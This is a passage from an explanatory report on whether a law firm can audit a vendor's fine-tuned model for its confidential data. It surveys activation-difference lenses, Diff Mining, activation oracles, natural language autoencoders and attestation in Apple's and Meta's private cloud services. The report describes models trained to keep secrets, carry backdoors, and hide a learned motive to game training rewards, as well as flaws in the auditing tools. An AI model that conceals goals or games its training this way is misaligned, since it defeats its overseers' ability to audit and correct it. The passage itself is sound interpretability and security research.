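But a grade of 2 requires little. In the grading instructions' example, "business strategy" would be enough for a model trained on documents about why productivity at Mercedes had risen. By that standard, an agent that examined a model tuned on firm B's merger files would succeed by answering "corporate law". Grade 4 can also require little. For false facts, it required about a quarter of the key facts in general form or a tenth of them exactly, so one exact fact was enough for the cake documents, which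 had seven. The agent in the cake example above got a 3 for describing technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, which identified the subject but left out the 450 degrees.

The vendor doesn't need to have kept the model from immediately before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared some fine-tuned chat models with their base models, from before any chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades were about the same, so the narrow training evidently still stood out from the changes made by chat training.

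### Why the model carries its subject everywhere

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes also changes how it processes unrelated text, such as a sentence about the weather. Overfitting means that a model fits its training data in ways that don't carry over to other text. Every fine-tuning document concerned baking, so the model could improve its predictions by making baking-related words more likely whatever the text, and nothing in training penalised this.

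If so, removing the lean should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, the researchers ran both models side by side and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the corresponding part from the original:

$$\tilde h=h^{\mathrm{ft}}+\frac{\bar\delta\cdot\big(h^{\mathrm{base}}-h^{\mathrm{ft}}\big)}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta.$$

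This restores the original value along the direction $\bar\delta$ and changes nothing else. In the invented example, $\bar\delta$ is (0.0, 0.7), so the formula resets only the second activation. For "The weather", (1.3, 0.9) becomes (1.3, 0.2).

In all three models, the replacement made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. Predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account implies, but got slightly worse in the Gemma model. The researchers repeated the test with 64 other directions, each the difference between two activations of the original model on chat text. These generally had almost no effect, but in Gemma they worsened predictions of ordinary text about as much as the real direction did, probably because fine-tuning had moved that model so far from the original that any replacement disrupted it. The Qwen and Llama results therefore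 support the overfitting account well, while the Gemma results neither confirm nor refute the part of it that concerns ordinary text.

### Adding unrelated data

The overfitting account also implies that the trace should fade if the training documents have less in common. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added increasing amounts of general web text.

Adding even one text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent averaged a grade above 2. At 1:2, text steered with the difference was barely closer to the fine-tuning documents than the model's normal answers were, although a few relevant words still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B.

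The researchers tested whether the models had simply learned less, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of the true and false accounts. Llama 3.2 1B learned the false facts less well when its training included other text. The loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so their traces weakened more than their learning of the facts did. This is the worst combination for firm B, because a model could still contain information from the firm's files after the lens has stopped revealing their subject.

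Models trained on a mix of bad advice and ordinary chat data still gave bad advice, and the agent with the lens still did better on them than the best agent without it.

The lens revealed even less about broad fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues compared the raw versions of three models with their chat versions, which had been trained on a wide range of conversations. The lens showed no clear trace of this training, apart from seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" at one position in one model. Yet chat training turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, a far bigger change in behaviour than learning a few false facts about cakes. Finding nothing with this lens is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned nothing.

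Three models adapted to describe medical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes still name the subject.

### One tenant's model and a pooled model

None of these experiments pooled files from several customers, so applying their results to tenant separation is an inference. A model or adapter tuned for one tenant resembles the easy case, because Firm B's merger files share a subject and a house style, much as the cake documents did. Training an adapter instead of all the weights would not hide the trace, since both methods left clear traces in Minder and colleagues' tests.

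When a tenant has a separate adapter, the policy layer already records who owns it, but the lens could check that record. If A handles only shipping and the lens finds signs of hospital mergers in the adapter labelled as A's, someone has probably trained it on the wrong files. This check would catch a whole misplaced collection, but a single stray memo among thousands of A's documents would presumably leave no trace in the average.

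Pooled fine-tuning resembles the hard case. If A and B contribute equally, B's files are diluted 1:1. With ten equal tenants the ratio is 1:9, far beyond the most diluted mixture in the experiments. Unlike random web text, the other tenants' documents may also have a lot in common with B's. If all the tenants are law firms, their files share legal drafting, and a constant bias towards contracts would improve predictions for all of them. The lens might then show "contract" and "clause" very clearly, but those words would fit A as well as B.

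### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Later work makes the hard case look less hopeless. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, including Minder and Dumas, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then finds the tokens that appear on the most lists.

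The method can detect words that are still far too improbable for the model to write. Fine-tuning might raise the probability of "cake" after "The weather" from one in a billion to one in a million, and nobody would see this in the model's answers.

Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on the cake documents, at every mixture from undiluted to 1:2. Agents that used Diff Mining also got better grades at each mixture. The comparison covers one small model and one subject, so it doesn't establish how far dilution can go before Diff Mining fails too.

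Kocher and colleagues also examined a model fine-tuned on two subjects, cakes and comments in computer code. They used a standard statistical technique to group tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same places. One group consisted almost entirely of English and Chinese tokens about baking. Another was mostly about code but included one "Cake". A third consisted of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents.

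This is the closest these studies come to pooled fine-tuning, and the separation is encouraging. But the files of two law firms share more vocabulary than cakes and code do. The third group may be more useful to B, since it suggests that distinctive document formatting can leave its own trace. If B used an unusual heading style, it might show up in the same way.

A larger test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns an AI system high marks in training, and then trained further to hide them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and "chocolate" was on the list at 12.5 percent of positions, while the ordinary word "for" was on it at 7.7 percent.

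Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to one of the 52 beliefs because they had the full list. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to guess what the model had learned about them.

The choice of texts also affected which words came up. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. An auditor working for B would therefore benefit from using contracts and questions about mergers as well as general web text.

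Diff Mining needs both models' scores for the whole vocabulary rather than their activations, so it still depends on the vendor's cooperation, as a probe does.

### From a subject to a record

Suppose one of these methods returns "merger", "termination" and "fee" for the vendor's pooled model. B would learn that the fine-tuning data included merger agreements, which the vendor may well have advertised. B still wouldn't know whether any of those agreements were its own or whether the model had stored the 3 percent from B's memo. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translate activation differences into sentences instead of single words, but B couldn't determine either of these things from a sentence about merger fees.

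*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) pursues the record itself. It aims to recover the actual wording of the training data from narrowly fine-tuned models, by exaggerating what fine-tuning changed while the model writes. If $\ell_{\mathrm{ft}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{base}}$ are the two models' scores for a possible next token, the usual form of this calculation is

$$\ell=(1+\beta)\,\ell_{\mathrm{ft}}-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{base}},$$

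where a larger $\beta$ means more exaggeration. Suppose the text so far is "The break-up fee is", and $\beta$ is 2.

| Next token | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning | Exaggerated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "4" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The fine-tuned model still prefers "4", so an ordinary question would not reveal B's figure. Exaggerating the effect of fine-tuning puts "3" ahead, which is much closer to what B wants to know. However, Kocher and colleagues point out that too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent, and some training content may not appear before that happens. The calculation would also give the same result if the 3 percent came from one of A's deals, because the score depends only on how fine-tuning changed the model, not on whose document caused the change.

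A record may also leave no trace on unrelated text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several of these methods in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, using models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a certain phrase or topic in the prompt switches on. Comparing activations or outputs failed when fine-tuning had not changed how the model handled ordinary text. Comparing the weights directly often still worked, but it also failed in some cases. B's fee could be just as hard to find if the model produces it only when someone asks about that deal.

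Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false because the same results appeared in the controls. Any comparison with the original model has this weakness, since it picks up everything that fine-tuning changed. Isolating B's contribution would again require the missing model $T(D)$, trained without B's files.

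A vendor could come close to it with little extra computing by fine-tuning on one tenant's files at a time and saving a copy of the model before and after each stage. The difference between the copies saved before and after training on B's files would come from those files alone. Each stage would also be narrow, and Minder and colleagues found the clearest traces in narrow fine-tuning. The auditor would still need the vendor's record of which tenant's files it used at each stage.

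## Activation explainers that put stored facts into words

A list of words such as "merger", "termination" and "fee" isn't enough for law firm B to know exactly what the vendor's model has learned about its deals. A sentence such as "the break-up fee was 3 percent" would be more useful to B. An activation explainer is a model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words or answers questions about them.

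To test these explainers, researchers need a model that contains a known fact but doesn't output it when asked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built three kinds of such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), and most later tests of explainers use those models or close copies.

### Models that act on a secret without stating it

| Model | The secret | Behaviour after fine-tuning |
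|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A single word, such as "gold" | Gives hints in a guessing game but never writes the word |
| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gives advice that fits, but answers that it has no such information |
| Hidden instruction | An instruction in the prompt, written in a code called Base64 | Follows the instruction but never decodes it for the user |

The Taboo and gender models come closer to B's situation, because their secrets are in the weights, not the prompt. The Taboo training data consists of 300 conversations that hint at the secret word but never contain it, so the model has to work out what the hints have in common.

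Cywiński and colleagues added at least ten unrelated chat examples for every example about the secret. Without them, narrow fine-tuning would have left traces in the activations for every text, as Minder and colleagues had found with the cake documents. An earlier draft lacked this chat data, and its methods for reading activations looked unrealistically good on the Taboo models.

A small language model acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with a secret-keeping model, plus the output of a tool that reads activations, and had to guess the secret. The tools included the Logit Lens and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned set.

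On ordinary requests, these readings improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the model before fine-tuning. Those readings did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with Base64, some of which the model could already decode.

### Stored facts and activated facts

The readings helped less when the prompt asked for the secret directly, and with Taboo models they hardly helped at all. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can decline such a request without using the secret in its computation, so the secret is present in the activations for only a fraction of the responses. The same model gave good hints when the prompt was about the game, so its weights contained the word throughout.

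A fact is stored if the model's weights would use it on some prompt, and activated if it is present in the activations for the current prompt. Methods that read activations detect only activated facts. Suppose B's deal had the code name Orion, and the pooled model computes the 3 percent figure only when a prompt mentions Orion. An auditor could read the activations for a million other prompts without finding the figure.

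Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, in Taboo models, fine-tuning had moved the activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the guessing game as on neutral prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B, the typical shift was 0.72 on game prompts and 0.18 on neutral ones, where 1 is the usual spread among the original model's activations for neutral prompts.

### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to answer questions about the model's activations. The auditor runs the audited model on some text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt then contains the layer number, one question mark for each recorded activation, and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

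After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the corresponding question mark:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The formula scales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so only the direction of $v_i$ affects the result. For example, if $h_i$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded activation $v_i$ of (0, 20) is scaled down to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9).

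The oracles learned from three kinds of task. In the first, they answered questions about the instructions an assistant had received, such as what tone to take. In the second, they answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, they predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. This task needs no human labels, so it can use any text. The full training set had about a million examples, and training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

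All the training activations came from the original model, so the tests on fine-tuned copies show whether an oracle can read information that was absent from its training data.

On the Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. On hidden instructions, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52. The researchers wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

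Another experiment used data that more closely resembles a client file. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six facts each, such as a favourite food and a country of origin. They generated 500 biographies and interviews per person and fine-tuned models on these texts. They gave each model only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the facts.

| Who answers | Correct |
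|---|---|
| Untrained copy of an open model, given the activations | about 5% |
| Oracle for an open model | about 14% |
| Oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% |
| The fine-tuned open models, asked directly | over 80% |

The name was the only clue in the prompt, so the improvement from 5 to 14 percent is evidence that the oracles recovered facts from fine-tuning. But the open models gave at least 80 of every 100 facts when asked, and the oracles found 14, so the oracles missed at least 66 that direct questions would have revealed.

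Some of those misses may have occurred because the facts were not in the activations. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, which suggests that a name alone may not activate the facts reliably. An auditor can't tell whether a fact was missing from the activations or the oracle failed to read it. B's memo would probably be even harder to recover, because it won't appear in 500 versions.

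### Invented and vague answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this fault and its opposite, answers too vague to refute. For example, "The text concerns a business matter" would be true of nearly every file B has.

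They trace part of the trouble to the questions about an assistant's instructions. The activations often don't contain the answers, so training on these questions may reward guessing. They replaced them with questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The activations from the first part had to make the answer plausible, but the text of the first part alone should not reveal it.

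With this and other changes, the overall score on Bauer and colleagues' own test suite rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Answers became more specific, but the researchers write that the improved oracles still frequently invent details.

One remedy needs no further training. The auditor asks the same question ten times and keeps an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo words, where the oracle's unfiltered accuracy was 46.6 percent, this left 19.4 percent of the cases, with 94.3 percent of the answers correct. For 1,000 cases, that means:

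| | Answers kept | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 466 | 534 |
| At least eight of ten agree | 194 | 183 | 11 |

The filter removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also 283 of the 466 correct ones. B could give a surviving answer much more weight, but could infer even less than before from the lack of one.

Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the activations contain. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle was right only half the time, yet the gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated flattering from non-flattering responses with an AUC of 0.83. An auditor who asked "Does this contain B's break-up fee?" and read only the answer could easily mistake this bias toward "No" for evidence that the fee was absent.

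### Blind spots for particular words

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an oracle works best when it trains on the model under audit. They used Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B and five secret words. The table covers models that gave hints and had trained only on Taboo data.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered | Exact word or close description |
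|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| The model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the model being tested did worst, and it mainly missed the secret word from its own training. When one model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the oracles' results differed less from one another.

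The information had still reached the oracle, since a probe on its activations could identify the word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23, the word's probability partly recovered. They conclude that the later layers fail to turn the information into the right word. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a word present in all the training activations never helps the oracle choose between answers, so it learns to ignore the word.

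A vendor would therefore do better to train its oracle on the model from before any tenant's data went in. The 94 percent in the table doesn't indicate how well that would work, because many of the activations came from text in which the model was hinting at the word, and the fine-tuning data contained no unrelated chat. Karvonen and colleagues had gotten 21 percent with prompts that asked for the secret directly and models trained with plenty of chat data.

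### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but usually nobody knows everything an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does without these answers by testing whether a description is enough to rebuild the activation.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The rebuilder receives only this text and produces an activation $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

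$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The rebuilder learns to reconstruct the original more closely. The describer learns by reinforcement and gets a higher reward when its text leads to a closer reconstruction.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the original activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt version is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.08. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, the fraction is $1-0.08/0.4=0.8$. The study's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

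This score doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked whether the finished descriptions contained a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning.

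The text doesn't have to be true to score well either. Descriptions often contained false claims about the input, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. "A merger agreement" would therefore be more trustworthy than "3 percent", although B cares about the figure.

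### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Like the Llama model that Kocher and colleagues examined, it had learned 52 false beliefs about what earns an AI system high marks in training. The Haiku model learned them from documents about an invented Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

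In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time when they had the autoencoder. Without it, they found the motive less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training texts did not include the documents about the study.

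This is progress on a hard task, but it concerned the motive behind the behaviour. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that the agents found, and a tenant's secrets are more like those habits than like the motive. The choice of layer also mattered, as explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer often included particular habits but not the motive that connected them.

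The describer also started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained something of the Oxford documents. A mention of the study could have come partly from them rather than from the activation. Likewise, in an audit of a pooled model, a describer that began as a copy could produce B's fee from its own weights. B would still learn that the pooled weights contained the fee, but not that the model uses it when answering A.

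Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Similarly, B would learn more from a searchable copy of the vendor's training data than from any explainer, if the vendor could show that the copy was complete.

### Reusing an explainer on fine-tuned copies

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. A vendor that fine-tunes its model every month would want to keep using the same autoencoder.

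Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested autoencoders for four open models, without retraining them, on 20 Taboo versions of each model. The table shows the average change in the fraction of variance explained.

| Model | Prompts about the game | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

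Most of the changes are small, but the largest model lost the most, and its loss was on the prompts where the secret mattered. Further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, changed one Qwen model so much that the old autoencoder was useless. Fine-tuning on a few firms' contracts involves far less training, but none of these studies tested a pooled model.

The researchers also subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copy on the same text and gave the describer the difference. A describer trained only on whole activations might be unable to interpret a difference, so they first tested it on word arithmetic within one model. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", and did the same with thousands of similar combinations. At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected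 word, here "queen", 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

Descriptions of the differences between models revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models, even though the prompts had nothing to do with the game. Hit rates were highest at positions before the user's text, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. Within the user's text, most hit rates were below 30 percent. Some secrets are therefore active even when the prompt doesn't elicit them, at least in models with a single secret.

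The descriptions often mentioned "book", and less often "song", for models with other secrets, so finding either word was weak evidence about a model's secret. "Merger" could cause similar false alarms in an audit of a legal assistant.

Further training on such differences, with a reward for naming the secret, raised the share of descriptions that named it from 9 to 36 percent on Qwen models with new words. On Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 6 to 10 percent. On three models that gave bad advice, an agent using the autoencoder scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 using an oracle and 3.55 using the older Activation Difference Lens.

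### Does an explainer only reconstruct the text?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. An explainer could recover that text and answer from it and general knowledge, without finding anything that fine-tuning had stored.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took four open models and used three Taboo versions of each, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which asked for the secret word but contained none of these words. The same describer, trained on the original model, then described all three versions' activations at the same positions.

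The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. At one position in one prompt, the description mentioned a celestial body for the moon version of Gemma-3-12B, boats for the ship version, and ice and weather for the snow version. The text and the describer were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the fine-tuned weights.

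This answers the objection for these models. The experiment is also the kind of test noninterference requires, because it changes only the training data and checks whether the result changes. B could use this test if the vendor trained copies of the model with different fees in B's memo.

It was still an easy case in other ways. Each model had one secret, which the researchers prompted it to reveal. They also knew which word to search for in the descriptions. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to pick it out from remarks about quiz formats and word puzzles, which make up most of the descriptions.

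### Recognising an activation without describing it correctly

A description can also be good enough to rebuild an activation and still get the important fact wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this by using the rebuilder to reconstruct an activation from each of several competing descriptions, then selecting the description whose reconstruction was closest to the original.

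The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the correct description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

| Change to the description | Average increase in the rebuilder's error |
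|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06 degrees |
| Light rewording that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

Harmless rewording lowered the training score far more than a false claim did, because the score rewards closeness to the whole activation, and one wrong word barely affects that. "A break-up fee of 4 percent" could be almost as good for rebuilding the activation as "a break-up fee of 3 percent".

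The study is a draft by one author, with one autoencoder and 35 conversations in the main comparison. It also assumes that the original descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in such descriptions, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would move the result towards 50 percent. The results also showed some sensitivity to meaning, because the original won only 48 to 51 percent of comparisons with versions in which a program had mechanically swapped one word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too irregular to be used to check any single claim.

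Denamganaï proposes adding false alternatives to the training, so that the describer must write descriptions that rule them out. This weakness affects the test with three secret words less, because the test needs only one word to differ between copies, and the rest of the description can be wrong.

### What a tenant audit would need

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Its researchers use independent methods to try to corroborate what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest before fully trusting it. Explainers would have to do more in a tenant audit than in the published tests.

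A pooled model may contain the files of fifty firms, whereas the secret-keeping models had one secret each, or two in Bersia and Gaintseva's last experiment. If a description mentions a 3 percent fee, the auditor has to find out which firm's fee it is. None of these experiments required that.

The auditor would also know less about what to look for than the one in Cywiński and colleagues' study, who was told what kind of secret each model had, such as a single word. B's auditor could search the descriptions for names and figures from B's files, but an auditor checking whether A's assistant contains anyone else's secrets wouldn't know which names and figures to search for.

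As with a probe, nobody knows the miss rate for such an audit. Oracles recovered 14 percent of the facts about invented people on open models. They recovered 21 percent of Taboo words in one study and 94 percent in another. Without a miss rate for the model and the kind of fact in question, B can't judge how far to trust a clean report.

A vendor could measure the auditors' miss rate by inventing 50 clients for each of 20 tenants and giving each client a fee drawn at random from 100 possible values. It would put these 1,000 facts into the pooled fine-tuning data, some once and some many times, and keep another 1,000 out. One group of auditors would get the clients' names, as B's auditor would, and another would get nothing. If the first group named the correct fee and tenant for 150 of the planted facts, its miss rate would be 85 percent. The vendor could use the facts kept out of training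 to measure how often auditors report a fee the model never learned.

The vendor would have to run all of this itself or give the auditors the model's activations. It would also have to restrict who reads the results, because a working explainer would write out B's break-up fee in plain words. A's lawyers therefore could not be allowed to run it.

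## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: verifying the process instead of the model

If a tenant can find out exactly which software a model server runs, it can check some things about the server without reading any activations. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on this idea. Introduced in 2024, PCC handles requests (such as summarising an email) that need a larger model than the user's iPhone or Mac can run. Apple promised that nobody but the user, not even its own staff, could read a request, and that no trace of it would remain after the answer.

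Customers usually have to take such promises on trust. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the user's device checks the server before sending anything.

### From signed software to a deleted request

Suppose a partner at law firm B asks an iPhone to summarise the merger memo. Apple has already compiled and signed a software image containing everything the server will run. The server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list of approved programs, and nobody can add to that list while the machine is running. Engineers cannot log in remotely, and log entries can leave the machine only if their types were fixed in advance.

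Apple also computes a hash of each image, a short number that in practice changes whenever anything in the image changes. It calls this number the measurement and enters it in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outsiders tools to study the images, which Apple promises to publish within 90 days. B's phone may therefore trust a release that no outsider has examined yet. Apple could still release bad software, but doing so would leave evidence in the log.

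The next step is hardware attestation. The server sends the phone a signed statement that contains the measurement $m$ of its running software and its public encryption key $k$. The signing key never leaves the hardware, and Apple certifies a server only after inspecting its components. The phone verifies the signature, looks for $m$ in the public log, and encrypts the memo so that only the holder of the private key matching $k$ can read it. The statement has to contain $k$ as well as $m$ because an attacker could otherwise copy a genuine statement and attach a different key.

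The phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers, and the machines that route the traffic cannot decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. An attacker who has taken over one server therefore can't easily direct B's requests to that server.

The server deletes each request after answering it. It also regularly recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, in case text has survived there, as it did for 11 of 12 tenants on the llama.cpp server. Each restart replaces the disk's encryption key, so anything already written to the disk becomes unreadable.

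If the hardware keeps its keys secret and the measurement covers everything that affects how the machine behaves, B knows which program received the memo. Users of GIFT-CC check its monitor in a similar way. But B can't tell from the measurement whether the program is correct. With attestation, a client could have confirmed the llama.cpp server's exact version in all 200 trials, and the server would still have handed one client's conversation to another. Somebody has to read the code to find the missing ownership check.

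### The move to Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in data centres that Apple controlled. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors in Google Cloud. The service on Apple's chips continues.

This adds companies whose hardware B has to trust. To address this, Apple keeps a public-style, append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation also depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chip should not be enough to forge an attestation. Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

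Not all of this was in place at the announcement. Apple wrote that the Google version would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide for later in the year.

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, also proposed a scale for cloud AI services. Level 0 relies on the provider's policies. Level 1 adds a measured, sealed-off server, and level 2 adds public verification and protection against the targeting of particular users. Level 3 adds protection against sophisticated side channels and tampering with hardware before delivery. Apple places its own service at the top, but the scale is useful to buyers because a vendor that advertises "confidential computing" may offer only level 1.

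### What outside examiners found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined the software on Apple's devices and sent their own PCC requests. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, but found that outsiders cannot compile the published source code into the same image that Apple runs. Apple has released only part of the source, so researchers have to reverse-engineer machine code to learn what the logged image does.

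Some checks did not work as documented. Each request carries two kinds of token to show that the device may use the service. Apple's published code verifies the signature on one kind, but the server still processed requests after Dittmar and colleagues overwrote that signature with zeros. The check seems to be switched off. Tokens meant for a single use also worked two to five times. Neither fault exposes anyone's memo, since a request still needs a valid token of the second kind, but they show that reading the source code is not enough to know how the service behaves. Apple acknowledged the reports and changed only its documentation.

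The researchers also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's deletion promise. This is weaker evidence than the design, because a model can run on another client's conversation without its answers showing it, as Phi-4 usually did on the llama.cpp server.

Meta runs a comparable service for WhatsApp messages, on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes much the same steps, with another company, currently Cloudflare, keeping the log. Before the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the problems.

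| Fault | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after taking the measurement | Use a setting to load a program that copies every message | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | Add a fake device that reads protected memory | A start-up program that verifies the tables |
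| The phone believed the firmware's own account of its security updates | Run old firmware with known holes | A check against AMD's signed certificate |
| The signed statement contained nothing specific to the connection | Reuse a statement from one compromised server indefinitely | A random number from the phone in every statement |

In all four cases the phone would have accepted the attestation. The cryptography worked, but the measurement or the phone's check left something out. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits thinks such services are feasible but expects other developers to repeat these mistakes.

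Attestation also does little about side channels, such as response times. Meta notes that AMD's protected hardware is not meant to stop some side-channel attacks, so the software has to deal with them. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, and found that timing differences in the relay might reveal who had sent a request. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many users creates so much noise.

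### What a measured model file proves

Apple and Meta both protect the model's weights as well as the code. Meta records the weights in its public log. A vendor that did the same could prove to law firms A and B that their answers come from the same weights file and that nobody has swapped it since the last audit.

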